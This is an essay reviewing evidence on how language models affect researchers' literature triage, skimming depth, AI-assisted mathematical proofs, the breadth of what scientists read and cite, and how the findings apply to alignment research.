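A researcher's instructions to a model can filter out surprising papers. *Omakase* (2026) describes a trial system that emailed researchers new papers twice a week, each with two or three sentences on why it was relevant. The system kept the papers most similar to the examples in a document about the researcher's interests, which began with their five latest publications. This is a sensible way to keep up with a subject, but it tends to remove papers from outside that subject, and Kim and colleagues found that researchers credit many of those.

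Few designers of paper recommenders have tried to surprise readers. *Recent Advances and Trends in Research Paper Recommender Systems* (2025) found that only one of the works it reviewed explicitly dealt with serendipity.

One option is to make the tool favour papers unlike those the reader already knows. *RESEARCHHUB* (2026) tested this on 500 simulated readers of biomedical preprints. Each reader "knew" five closely related papers, and the system had to include a sixth in its top ten. A mild preference for novelty made the recommended papers 14% more distant from the known ones, and the system still found the sixth paper 75% of the time. A stronger preference made them 31% more distant, but the success rate fell to 32%.

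The test measures the wrong thing for a reader who wants surprises, so the loss may matter less than it appears to. The sixth paper was a near neighbour of the other five, so a list of excellent papers from elsewhere would have scored zero. The result shows how quickly familiar papers disappear from the list, but not whether the papers that replaced them were good.

The wording of the request may matter too. *Multi-Objective Recommendation in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which language models recommended better when they judged unexpectedness and relevance separately than when they judged serendipity as a whole. The survey covers recommender systems in general, so the finding may not carry over to sorting papers. A reader could easily try it by asking for two scores per abstract, one for how far it is from their work and one for how useful it might be.

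Rewriting the search to find distant papers has had mixed results. In one technique, a model writes the abstract of an imaginary paper that would solve the problem, and the abstract is then used to search for real papers like it. In Jung and colleagues' test, this raised the success rate of a keyword search from 16% to 44%. In Kim and colleagues' test, two versions of the technique roughly halved the recall of an embedding search. The second test used a far larger library and a different kind of search, either of which could explain the difference.

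Telling a tool what to leave out often fails. In Pan and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6-Sol found 82% of the right papers for requests about a particular task or dataset, but only 41% for requests that set limits on what to include. Agents sometimes searched for terms they had been told to exclude. Someone who wants unfamiliar work should therefore describe what they want and remove familiar papers from the results afterwards.

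Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested more directly how well models find contrary evidence. They had ten models answer questions by searching small collections of made-up documents. When the request contained a wrong hypothesis, two versions of GPT-5.6 found much less of the evidence against it, and their accuracy fell by more than 40 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 hardly changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 still found the opposing evidence as often as before but gave more wrong answers. Asking an open question is safer than asking for support for one's own idea.

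Xiao and Yu also tried telling models to look for opposing evidence. Models that opened more of it sometimes became less accurate, while others improved without opening much more. This is less of a problem for triage than for answering questions, because readers only need to see the opposing papers on the list and can weigh them themselves.

None of these experiments had researchers judge the usefulness of papers found with a prompt for distant analogies. A reader could run a small version alone by shuffling together ten papers from an ordinary request and ten from a request for methods that other fields use on a similar problem, then marking the ones worth a first pass before checking which request each came from.

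## Does faster skimming leave more time for deep reading?

The filter in the 1,000-abstract example saves its user about 25 hours of scanning. *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology* (Duede, Gross and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect that the user will read the best papers less thoroughly, even with the extra time. In its mathematical model of research, scientists who can find promising projects faster do less with each one.

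### A rule for picking berries

The model comes from the study of how animals look for food. When someone picks berries from a bush, the last few take a long time to find. According to the marginal value theorem, which Eric Charnov published in 1976, the picker should leave a bush once it yields berries more slowly than the average for the whole trip, including the walks between bushes. If the next bush is far away, the picker should stay longer. Wolfe reports in *The marginal value theorem (usually) tells you when it is time* that people follow this rule in simple laboratory tasks. In *Information foraging*, Pirolli and Card (1999) applied the idea to reading, modelling how people choose which information to pursue and how long to stay with a source.

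In Duede and colleagues' version, a researcher spends a fixed time s finding out a project's value, v. The researcher then either drops the project and starts again, or develops it for a time t and gets a benefit of v·u(t), where u(t) is the share of the project's value obtained in that time. This share rises towards 1, but each extra hour adds less than the one before.

The researcher wants to maximize λ, the average benefit per hour over many projects. λ is also what an hour would have yielded in its best alternative use, so it makes sense to stop developing a project when another hour on it would add less than an average hour spent finding and developing others.

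Shortening s raises λ, because the researcher gets through the search faster. Some projects that were worth developing no longer are, because the researcher can now find a better one quickly. The researcher also stops sooner on the remaining projects, because each extra hour of polishing now means giving up more elsewhere.

### Ten-minute and one-minute skims

Duede and colleagues don't apply their model to reading, but it carries over easily if s is the time a skim takes and t is the time spent on the paper afterwards. The numbers here are invented. Suppose 10% of papers are worth 10 units to the reader, the rest are worth 1, and a skim reveals which is which. Suppose also that

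u(t) = 1 − e^(−t/60)

with t in minutes, so the reader gets 63% of a paper's value in the first hour and 86% in two. The best possible λ then satisfies

λs = E[max(v·u(t) − λt)]

The left side is the benefit the reader gives up by skimming. The right side is the average gain from whatever the reader does next, after subtracting λ for each minute it takes. E is the average over good and ordinary papers, and "max" means the reader picks the best t for each paper, which can be zero.

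For a good paper, the best t is 60 × ln(10 / 60λ). With a ten-minute skim, the equation gives 60λ = 2.46 units an hour, so the reader spends 60 × ln(4.07), or about 84 minutes, on each good paper. The table compares this with a one-minute skim, using the 860-minute monthly reading budget from earlier.

| | Ten-minute skim | One-minute skim |
|---|---|---|
| Papers skimmed in a month | 47 | 207 |
| Good papers read | 4.7 | 21 |
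| Minutes on each good paper | 84 | 32 |
| Share of its value obtained | 75% | 41% |
| Share of all time spent past the skim | 46% | 76% |
| Benefit per hour | 2.46 | 5.91 |

Faster skimming leaves about 11 hours a month for reading instead of 6.5, but the reader spreads that time over more than four times as many papers and so spends much less on each.

The reader also becomes choosier. A paper is worth opening only if its first minutes yield more than λ, which in this example means a value above 60λ. Faster skimming raises that threshold from about 2.5 to 5.9. The slow skimmer would spend 43 minutes on an occasional paper worth 5, and the fast skimmer would not open it.

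The reader isn't making a mistake here, since the total benefit per hour rises about 2.4 times. Even if the one-minute skim missed half the good papers, which is possible given how language models sort papers, the benefit per hour would still be about twice that of an accurate ten-minute skim.

Between 1977 and 2012, the number of articles faculty read rose and the time they spent on each fell. Quicker searching may have contributed, but so may growing workloads or a larger literature.

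### When faster skimming deepens reading

The result depends on the shape of u(t). In the example, the first minute with a paper is the most valuable, so a reader with plenty of other good papers has little reason to keep reading for the last quarter of its value. But someone hoping to find a hidden inconsistency, as Maxwell did, may get nothing until they understand the whole argument.

In the extreme case, a good paper yields all its benefit only once the reader has finished Keshav's second and third passes, which take a beginner 330 minutes. With ten-minute skims, the reader gets through 20 papers a month and reads two of them in full. With one-minute skims, they get through 25 and read about two and a half in full. Each full reading takes as long as before, so all the saved time goes into more deep reading. But the benefit per hour rises by only about a quarter, because skimming already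 took up little of the month.

Many papers probably fall between these extremes. Duede and colleagues' model includes a required period of work that yields nothing by itself, such as formatting a manuscript. For a reader, this could be learning the notation. If that takes the first hour with a paper and the benefits then build up as before, faster skimming cuts the time spent on each good paper from 160 minutes to 133, and the reader gets 70% of its value instead of 81%. The reader still becomes less thorough, but the change is much smaller.

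The model also assumes that good papers never run out. The fast skimmer in the table needs 21 good papers a month, but suppose the reader's subject produces only 60 candidates a month, six of them good. The slow skimmer doesn't reach the end of the list. The fast skimmer finishes it in an hour and has 800 minutes left for the six good papers, or 133 minutes each, enough to get 89% of their value. With these numbers, faster skimming increases the time per paper whenever there are fewer than about nine good papers a month.

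Someone following one narrow theoretical question may run out of good papers to read by the middle of the month, but someone looking for ideas anywhere in science never will. This second reader is the most tempted to read shallowly and the most likely to want a model's help with skimming.

A tool that speeds up the reading itself has a different effect. Duede and colleagues show that researchers become more thorough when the later stage of development gets faster, because they then achieve more with each extra hour. If a model's explanations let the one-minute skimmer read twice as fast, the reader would spend 22 minutes on a good paper instead of 32, but get 51% of its value instead of 41%. If a tool made both skimming and reading ten times faster, the reader would get as much from each paper as before, in a tenth of the time. This assumes that people learn as much from an explanation as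 from working something out, and Melumad and Yun's experiments give some reason to doubt that.

Duede and colleagues deliberately assume that language models make no extra errors and cost almost nothing, and that journals and employers don't change what they reward. Their model also treats the total value of projects as the sum of their individual values, but a paper's value to a reader often depends on what else they have read. Someone who has read 49 of Casper's 50 papers in one subfield may get more from the last one than from a better paper on an unfamiliar subject.

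Skimming faster doesn't guarantee deeper reading. Setting aside a fixed number of hours for one or two papers a month would protect time for it, but the reader would get through fewer papers overall.

### Breadth from models, depth from people

A more ambitious plan is to leave nearly all the scanning to models and have people concentrate on understanding. The mathematician Terence Tao argued for something like this in *Terence Tao*, an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that AI excels at breadth and human experts at depth, and that science has focused on depth because people can't do breadth. He suggested that AI systems could map a new area and make the easy observations, leaving "islands of difficulty" for experts.

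Tao's papers had become richer and broader, but not deeper. They had more code, pictures and numerical results, along with much more thorough literature searches, but he still solved the hardest part with pen and paper.

*AI in Science* makes the related argument that AI is a better way to search through possible combinations and that human judgement is indispensable where data are sparse.

The main drawback Tao described is the need to check AI's output. AI can suggest thousands of ideas, but he often found that pursuing its suggestions for a difficult step wasted more time than it saved. In The Decoder's *Terence Tao argues AI could bring division of labor to math*, he says that how much people can usefully automate depends on how strictly they verify the results.

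Mathematical claims are checked unusually strictly, so mathematics is a good place to see what a model's breadth can do. Two results from later in 2026 show how much that breadth contributed and whether people still supplied the depth.

### Points in the plane

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. His best arrangement was a square grid. The number 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a point well inside a large grid has 16 others at a distance of √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes that distance 1. Numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways give more pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. For any fixed ε above zero, he expected the number of pairs to be below n^(1+ε) once n was large enough.

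An internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof and comments from nine mathematicians. The model replaced the grid's whole numbers with a sequence of ever larger number systems, then projected the points onto the plane. In the simplified proof, ε is only about 6 × 10^−38, but any positive value is enough to refute the conjecture.

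The problem belongs to discrete geometry, but the proof uses tools from algebraic number theory, in particular infinite "class field towers", which number theorists have studied since the work of Golod and Shafarevich. Two of the nine commentators, Arul Shankar and Melanie Matchett Wood, are familiar with this kind of number theory but had never come across the problem. Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI asked to check the proof because he knew about such towers, had little experience with the problem.

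The two fields already had some connection, however. Erdős's grid relied on number theory, and mathematicians had used similar towers to build codes and pack spheres. The tools were therefore only moderately distant from the problem, like most of the useful analogies in Dunbar's laboratories.

Breadth was also only part of what the discovery required. Thomas Bloom lists four things a mathematician would have needed:

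- to spend a lot of time on the problem
- to try seriously to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed
- to think it worthwhile to generalise the grid to other number systems
- to know enough class field theory to see that existing results could finish the job

Only the last is mainly a matter of knowing another field. Jacob Tsimerman knew the number theory and had tried to build a counterexample from number systems of limited size. He had thought of letting the size grow, but found the idea intimidating. Will Sawin explains why others would have given up too. If the number system stays fixed, the natural generalisation gives the same bound as Erdős's grid, so there is no sign that a different system would help. A geometer who had skimmed an abstract about class field towers probably would not have got past this point.

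An abridged version of the model's reasoning accompanies OpenAI's *Model disproves discrete geometry conjecture*. Shankar describes the model trying ideas from a wide range of mathematics and moving on quickly, then working quite methodically once it reached the crucial one. This resembles scanning followed by deep reading, except that the model did both. W. T. Gowers warns that each step may have involved more than the written reasoning shows.

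The proof therefore doesn't fit Tao's division of labour well. The model found the distant tool and did the difficult work of applying it. People checked the proof, simplified it and traced its ideas to earlier papers that the model hadn't properly cited. Sawin, for instance, saw that one prime number was enough where the model had used many.

Wood thinks the same experts would have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent as much time looking for one as they spent studying the model's proof. But nobody had a reason to bring them together. On this view, the experts collectively had the necessary breadth already, but no one knew this problem needed it.

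### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread out, had been open for more than 150 years. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) compiled and checked all 175,187 files and found no errors.

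*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes a proof that combines long chains of "theta lifts", which carry information between different families of highly symmetric functions, with methods from the study of symmetries among the solutions of equations. The proof uses these tools to get an estimate about primes, then derives the hypothesis from that estimate using classical analysis. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. This is a very wide range of work, though mostly within one discipline.

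Alpöge supplied some of the breadth here. He had hoped to work on the problem since he was a student, and had tried to become familiar with every tool that might matter. He steered the work towards combining two quite different ideas that had succeeded in a simpler setting, and identified the right setting for the full problem. Claude then went far beyond him in working out the argument.

People still have to do most of the work of understanding. Rubinstein has written a 265-page working guide, with the help of several models, that reduces the hypothesis to 13 statements the guide doesn't itself prove. For now, the detailed argument is in the Lean code, which mathematicians are still trying to understand.

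### Recognising a useful lead

The main objection to leaving broad reading to models is that a person needs wide knowledge to recognise a useful lead. Alpöge's preparation supports this objection, and one participant in Portenoy and colleagues' study of Bridger had the same concern about algorithms from theoretical computer science.

An invented example shows how much time this ability could save. Suppose a model suggests 50 papers from distant fields, one of which would solve the reader's problem, and it takes two hours to find out whether a paper helps. Checking all of them takes 100 hours. A reader who knows enough about those fields to discard half of the useless ones at a glance needs only about 51 hours. But if the reader wrongly discards the useful paper, none of the remaining papers will solve the problem.

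The unit distance proof shows that one person doesn't always need this knowledge. OpenAI's model produced a complete argument, so the company only had to find people who could check it. Torres also reports that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October 2026, most of them from a single prompt. When a model can finish the work and someone can verify it, nobody has to recognise the lead early.

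A suggestion to read about an unfamiliar subject is much harder to judge than a finished proof. If no experiment or proof can quickly show whether the reading would help, the reader has to decide how many hours to spend on it, and wide knowledge improves that decision. A colleague from the other field can sometimes supply that knowledge, but the reader still has to know enough to tell whom to ask.

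Both results are also famous successes. Wood points out that the unit distance proof doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. When Tao spoke to Patel, AI had a success rate of about 1% or 2% in systematic tests on Erdős's problems, though models have improved a great deal since then.

It is also too early to know how much scanning a researcher can leave to models from the start of a career. Tao describes himself as a fox, someone who knows a little about many things, and Alpöge spent years collecting tools. Both built this breadth before they had a model to supply it. A newcomer who never scans may get excellent shortlists from a model but be worse at choosing from them, so some reading outside one's own subject seems a reasonable precaution.

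## Have language models widened or narrowed what scientists read?

Three large studies of what scientists open, cite and write about seem to disagree about the effect of AI. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that scientists drew on more varied literature once they had language models. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which Nature published in January 2026, found that research using AI covers a narrower range of topics. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the trend in topic variety hardly changed after 2022 in most disciplines.

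Much of the disagreement comes from what each team measured.

| Study | What the researchers measured | What they compared |
|---|---|---|
| Kusumegi and colleagues | Documents that readers opened and authors cited | People with and without language models, before and after |
| Hao and colleagues | Topics of natural science papers | Papers that use AI methods and papers that don't |
| Bekkerman and colleagues | Topics of papers in five disciplines | Trends before and after the end of 2022 |

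### What readers opened and authors cited

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot based on GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing. Kusumegi and colleagues had records of 246 million views and downloads of arXiv papers, including which search engine each reader came from. They compared how reading changed among people who came from Bing with how it changed among people who came from Google. Nahm and colleagues made a similar comparison between libraries that had moved their journals and libraries that hadn't.

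After the chatbot arrived, Bing's readers opened books at a 26.3% higher rate relative to Google's readers. The median age of the documents they opened fell by 0.18 years (about two months), and those documents had fewer citations. The researchers think the rate for books rose because the chatbot can find material buried in long texts.

The records show which search engine the reader used but not whether they used its chatbot, so ordinary Bing searches may have diluted the effect. The 26.3% is also a relative increase, and most documents on arXiv are papers, so it could amount to few additional books.

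Kusumegi and colleagues then looked at what authors cited. They used the words in each abstract to estimate whether a language model had helped write it, and counted an author as an adopter from their first paper that appeared to have had such help. The table shows how adopters' references changed, compared with those of authors who showed no sign of using a model.

| Change after adoption | arXiv | bioRxiv (biology) | SSRN (mainly social science) | All three |
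|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations to books | +14.1% | +7.8% | +2.5% | +11.9% |
| Median age of references, in years | −0.44 | −0.22 | −0.42 | −0.38 |
| Citation impact of the works cited | −4.3% | −0.8% | −0.9% | −2.3% |

The SSRN changes in books and citation impact are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The other changes are in the same direction but modest, and they may overlap because newer papers have had less time to collect citations.

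These results are good evidence against the worry that language models lead everyone back to the classics. They are weaker evidence about whether models help people find ideas in other fields, because books, recent papers and obscure papers can all come from the reader's own field. For example, a researcher who replaces a famous 2019 paper on image recognition with a little-known 2023 paper on the same topic isn't reading more widely.

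The study also can't show that the models caused the change. Someone who moves to a new topic may start using a chatbot and citing newer work at the same time. The study's data end in June 2024, before people began using tools that search repeatedly and write long reports.

### Later evidence on citing across fields

Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured the range of subjects more directly in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, which followed 775,323 scientists, most of them in biomedicine. Scientists published in an average of 2.3 fields in 2022 and 2.8 in 2025. The 2025 figure was 15.6% above the earlier trend. The share of references from outside the citing paper's field reached 37.4%, about two percentage points above the trend.

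Scientists whose papers showed the strongest signs of AI writing already worked across more fields than others before 2023, and the gap then widened. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people who like to explore were more likely to adopt the tools, which may then have reinforced the habit. They don't claim that the tools caused the change, since remote collaboration after the pandemic and new funding could also have contributed.

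Established scientists moved furthest from their earlier reference habits, while junior scientists changed little. This fits the concern that people need some background to make use of a model's suggestions, though junior scientists may also have stayed in one area to build a reputation.

*AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge* (Yan and Ni, 2026) studied about two million papers from 2021 to 2024, comparing each author's work in a field with their work in that field in other years. Papers with more AI-like prose tended to cite a wider range of fields, but this association weakened from 1.28 in 2021 to 0.46 in 2024 on the study's scale.

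Authors who used AI did not necessarily start citing more narrowly. In 2021, before ChatGPT, the measure mostly picked up standardised prose, which may have been more common in papers that drew on several fields. Once many people used chatbots to polish ordinary papers, AI-like prose would have become a weaker sign that a paper drew on several fields. Yan and Ni offer another explanation, that AI makes it easier to recombine literature close to the author's own subject.

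The evidence from papers that contain invented references is less encouraging. According to *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, the real references in these papers also go more often to productive, highly cited authors than those in similar papers do. Models similarly favour well-known work when they suggest citations from memory. Authors who let invented references through probably check their references least, so their lists may be closest to what a model would choose on its own.

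That finding is compatible with the fall in citation impact that Kusumegi and colleagues found. A famous researcher's latest paper has few citations at first, so a reader can move towards less-cited papers and more prominent authors at the same time.

### Good prose is a worse guide than it was

Language models have also changed what readers can learn from an abstract. Kusumegi and colleagues scored how complex the writing was in preprints posted since 2023, using sentence and word length. Among papers with no sign of AI help, those with more complex writing were more likely to be published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but among AI-assisted papers, they were less likely to be.

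Publication by June 2024 is a rough measure of quality, because many good preprints were still under review. But the researchers found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Promotional language showed a similar pattern.

Someone who spends two minutes on each abstract can't check the proof or the data, and may take sophisticated prose as a sign that the authors know their subject. That sign was always unreliable, and now a language model can write sophisticated prose even for bad research. The reader usually doesn't know which papers a model helped write.

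Readers also have more papers to sort. Authors who adopted language models went on to post 36% to 60% more preprints than comparable authors who didn't, depending on the archive. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors and reviewers will respond by relying more on authors' reputations and institutions. A reader who did the same would save time, but would mostly read researchers who were already well known.

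Rejecting abstracts that sound like AI isn't a good solution either. Bekkerman and colleagues found that "delve", a word many people associate with ChatGPT, peaked in 2024 and then declined sharply, so a reader who had learned to watch for it would soon have needed to look for other words. In *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared citations to health informatics papers over equal periods after publication and found no consistent advantage or disadvantage for the AI-assisted ones.

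Figures and error bars are probably a better guide than style, but Keshav leaves them for the second pass. Readers who have to look at them during triage will get through fewer papers.

### Papers that use AI methods

Hao and colleagues studied the use of AI methods in research, not literature search. They trained a model to recognise papers that use these methods and applied it to 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025. It identified 310,957, or 0.75%. Common methods included support vector machines, an older technique for sorting data into classes, and neural networks for analysing images.

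The study counts AI used in the research itself, not AI used to find papers. A geologist who classifies rocks with a neural network would count as using AI even if she found every reference by hand, while a chemist who found papers with a chatbot and then ran ordinary experiments would not. The study also leaves out computer science and mathematics, because researchers in those fields develop AI methods themselves.

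To compare the range of topics, Hao and colleagues turned each paper into an embedding of 768 numbers. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from the same discipline, found the average position c of each set, and measured the distance from c to the paper furthest away:

knowledge extent = max |pᵢ − c|

Here pᵢ is the position of paper i. Across 1,000 repetitions, the median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

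The 4.63% is a difference between two groups of papers. Hao and colleagues describe it as AI shrinking the range of topics that scientists study, but they didn't observe a decline over time. Adding AI papers to the literature can't reduce the range of topics it covers. They narrow science only if the researchers would otherwise have worked on something more unusual. Some of the gap may also come from shared vocabulary, since papers that use similar methods describe them in similar words.

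The team also found that papers citing the same earlier work cite each other less when that work is an AI paper. "Follow-on engagement", the share of pairs of citing papers in which one cites the other, was 22% lower around AI papers. Ten citing papers form 45 pairs, so nine citations among them would give an engagement of 20%, and a 22% drop would leave about seven citations.

The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* calls these groups "lonely crowds", because many people work on a popular topic without building on one another's work. A reader who follows references backwards from one recent paper is therefore more likely to miss the closest competing papers, which it may not cite. Looking through everything that cites the original work is slower but more likely to find them.

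The papers that cite a given AI paper covered a slightly wider range of research (by 3.46%) than those that cite other papers, so the clustering doesn't seem to come from AI papers having narrower uses. Hao and colleagues found that the supply of data was a more likely cause. AI methods were more common in topics whose papers often mentioned data, and this link grew stronger over time. Papers published since 2023 showed a similar pattern, but the researchers consider those results preliminary.

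Individual AI papers can still be unusual even if AI papers tend to cluster. Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, studied over a million publications and found that those using AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth on measures that combine novelty with citations. Papers that applied existing AI tools did best at combining existing knowledge in new ways. Some of this may be almost automatic, because a biology paper that uses a machine-learning tool combines two literatures that biologists rarely combined before.

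### What happened when AI supplied the data

If scientists use AI where data are plentiful, an AI system that creates data in neglected areas should lead more of them to work there. AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, is a good test of this. Finding one shape by experiment had often taken months or years. In July 2021, researchers suddenly gained free access to predictions for hundreds of thousands of proteins.

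*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) compared proteins that had no known structure before the release with proteins that already had one. Basic research on the first group rose by 15% to 40% relative to the second. Scientists kept determining structures by experiment at almost the same rate, and seem to have used the predictions to help.

Because the release was sudden, this is stronger causal evidence than a comparison of scientists who chose to use AI with those who didn't. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) used the same event in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* and also reported that AI can redirect research, in their case at the level of whole fields.

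Hill and Stein have so far found no sign that the shift towards less-studied proteins has reached early drug development. AlphaFold2 also gave scientists new facts about proteins, whereas a chatbot that recommends an obscure paper on a neglected protein helps them find the paper but doesn't make the next experiment any easier.

### Topics across whole disciplines

Bekkerman and colleagues analysed about 2.5 million full texts from 2015 to 2025, in computer science, mathematics, physics, health sciences and life sciences. They listed the scientific terms in each paper and how often it used them, then measured the average distance between random pairs of papers from the same discipline and year. For two papers with term frequencies P and Q, the distance is:

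√(H((P + Q)/2) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2)

H is entropy, which is higher when a paper's word use is spread over more terms. The distance is 0 if two papers use the same terms equally often and 1 if they share none. For example, if one paper uses only "transformer" and "robustness", in equal amounts, and another uses only "transformer" and "protein", also in equal amounts, each has an entropy of 1 and their average has an entropy of 1.5, so the distance is √0.5, or about 0.71. Real papers have far more terms and share few of them, so typical distances are close to 1.

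Mathematics and physics stayed almost flat. Computer science papers became steadily more alike, with a fall of 0.016 over the decade, but the trend began long before ChatGPT and slowed slightly after 2022. The researchers attribute the trend to the discipline converging on deep learning and, later, generative AI. "Language model" rose from 970th to 28th among computer science's most common terms.

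Health and life sciences seemed to converge much faster after 2022, mostly because of standard wording about licences, data and authors' contributions. When the team removed 105 such phrases, most of the effect disappeared. Health sciences still showed some sign of faster convergence, but only if the analysis included 2025.

With three years of data after 2022, Bekkerman and colleagues can't rule out a modest effect. The average distance between random pairs of papers also changes little when a new topic becomes popular. Suppose 5% of a discipline's papers moved to one topic, where the typical distance was 0.85 instead of 0.98. Only one random pair in 400 would have both papers in that topic, so the average would fall by about 0.0003.

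Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) got a different result in *More of the same?* by searching for close matches. They compared papers in eight fields with a fixed number of papers from the previous five years. The share of text that closely resembled a passage in the earlier papers averaged 0.43% from 2015 to 2020 and reached 1.34% in 2025. That year, a quarter of papers contained at least one such passage.

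These results don't contradict the stable averages, because more papers can have a close match while most remain very different from each other. The rise began in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, though AI writing may have added to it later. Only about 5% of the matched pairs had a detectable citation link. Some authors may not have known about the similar work, but stock phrasing could also explain many of the matches.

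### Wider reading, narrower papers

Scientists can read more widely without choosing more varied topics. In a study of 69,209 health informatics papers, Feng and colleagues found that those with signs of AI assistance cited more works, from a wider range of topics, than other recent papers did. But each of these papers covered fewer topics itself, and its title and abstract were closer to the typical language of those topics. Whether AI seems to broaden or narrow research therefore depends on whether a study measures references or abstracts.

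Bekkerman and colleagues found that reference lists in health and life sciences grew faster after 2022, and suggested that researchers had begun using language models for literature reviews. A model can add references to a draft in seconds, so longer lists don't prove that anyone read more, and citations may now be weaker evidence of reading than they were.

Records of what people open avoid this problem, so the Bing comparison is especially useful despite its small effects. It doesn't show whether readers as a group cover more of the literature. As with the recommender systems discussed earlier, everyone can be led to the same papers, even if those papers are new to each reader. Someone could test this with the arXiv records by counting how many different papers a fixed number of visits reached before and after the chatbot arrived.

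The evidence so far suggests that early language models slightly widened what individual scientists opened and cited, with little sign that they made whole disciplines converge. The narrower range that Hao and colleagues found is a reason to worry about everyone applying AI to the same rich datasets, but it isn't evidence that searching the literature with a chatbot narrows reading.

### Tools that write whole reviews

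Newer "deep research" tools search repeatedly, choose sources and write a report with references. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) points out that these tools may affect both how researchers search and which works they cite. None of the large studies isolates the effect of these tools.

One small test shows how these tools could narrow reading in a new way. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) compared five AI tools with an existing review of 102 articles on the Spanish plume, a flow of warm air from Spain that can bring thunderstorms to north-west Europe. Some websites blocked the tools' automated requests even when the articles were free to read. One database's search covered only titles, abstracts and keywords, so it missed articles that used the term only in the main text.

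A feed can leave out a paper because few people have clicked on it. A research tool may miss a paper, however good or popular, because the publisher's website blocks software. If authors increasingly cite what these tools return, citations will shift toward papers that software can access.

The reports had problems too. The tools overstated how much the articles agreed, and one repeated a common description of the plume that conflicted with the original definition. Two tools suggested research gaps similar to those in the existing review, while another listed gaps that the articles had already pointed out, which would have been little help to someone looking for a new project.

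This was one topic in meteorology, so it can't show how often such failures happen elsewhere. Researchers can do a similar check by asking a tool for a review of a subject they know well, then finding out why any familiar papers are missing. If most of the missing papers come from the same publisher or database, they can search that source directly next time.

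## How far the evidence carries over to alignment research

Much alignment research never goes to a publisher. Researchers post arguments on forums, AI companies put safety results in long reports about their models, and some drafts circulate only as shared documents. The citation studies would miss most of this. Uzzi and colleagues, for example, identified unusual combinations by the journals a paper cites, so their method would leave out citations to forum posts.

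### A small literature in many places

In *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Kirchner and colleagues collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, and 707 alignment papers from arXiv, along with blogs, reports and newsletter summaries. They found a fast-growing field with several subfields developing in parallel. Theoretical work appeared mostly on the forum and applied work mostly on arXiv, so someone who searched only arXiv would have missed much of the theory. Posts outnumbered papers three to one, but a post can be a few paragraphs long, so the ratio overstates the forum's share.

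The most recent broad survey is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which covers the year to November 30, 2025. The team gathered more than 3,000 candidate links and kept about 800, compared with about 300 in its 2024 review and 200 in 2023. The increase is partly due to a more thorough search. The team estimates that the field grows by about 20% a year, which would double it in just under four years, whereas arXiv's monthly submissions nearly doubled in two years.

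Scanning all 800 items at two minutes each would take about 27 hours, or less than two months of the 14-hour monthly reading budget. Scanning one month of arXiv abstracts would take 1,400 hours. An alignment researcher can therefore look at nearly everything on a good list of the field's own work and doesn't need a popularity ranking. Deciding how much to read outside the field is much harder.

The list isn't complete, however. Arb Research left out policy, misuse and private documents, and admits that it mostly captured "legible work on legible problems". Other counts include different kinds of work. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) found 497 papers focused on alignment among 37,260 abstracts in the ACL Anthology, a library of research on language processing. *What holds AI safety together?* mapped co-authorship using 200 papers, and a commenter suspected that adding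 the papers on organisations' own websites would bring the total to 400 or 500.

Inconsistent vocabulary makes the boundary harder to find. Some academics write about "steerability" instead of alignment, so Arb Research had to search for both. Terms also vary within a subfield. In *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*, Nanda gives five names for essentially the same experimental technique. A keyword search for any one of them could miss papers that use the others.

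### Is the field still young?

Sotala asked when it makes sense to ignore existing work. In alignment, the obvious reason to do so was that the field was young, but some parts of it are now crowded, while others have only a handful of people. The table gives Arb Research's estimates of the number of full-time researchers in five research programmes, and the number of outputs it listed for each over the year.

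| Research programme | Full-time researchers | Outputs listed |
|---|---|---|
| A mathematical theory of agents and what it means for them to be aligned (the "learning-theoretic agenda") | 3 | 6 |
| How the brain produces social and moral instincts, as a model for AI | 1–5 | 6 |
| Removing dangerous knowledge from trained models | 10–50 | 18 |
| Testing what models are capable of | 100+ | 34 |
| Attacking models to find their weaknesses | 100+ | 57 |

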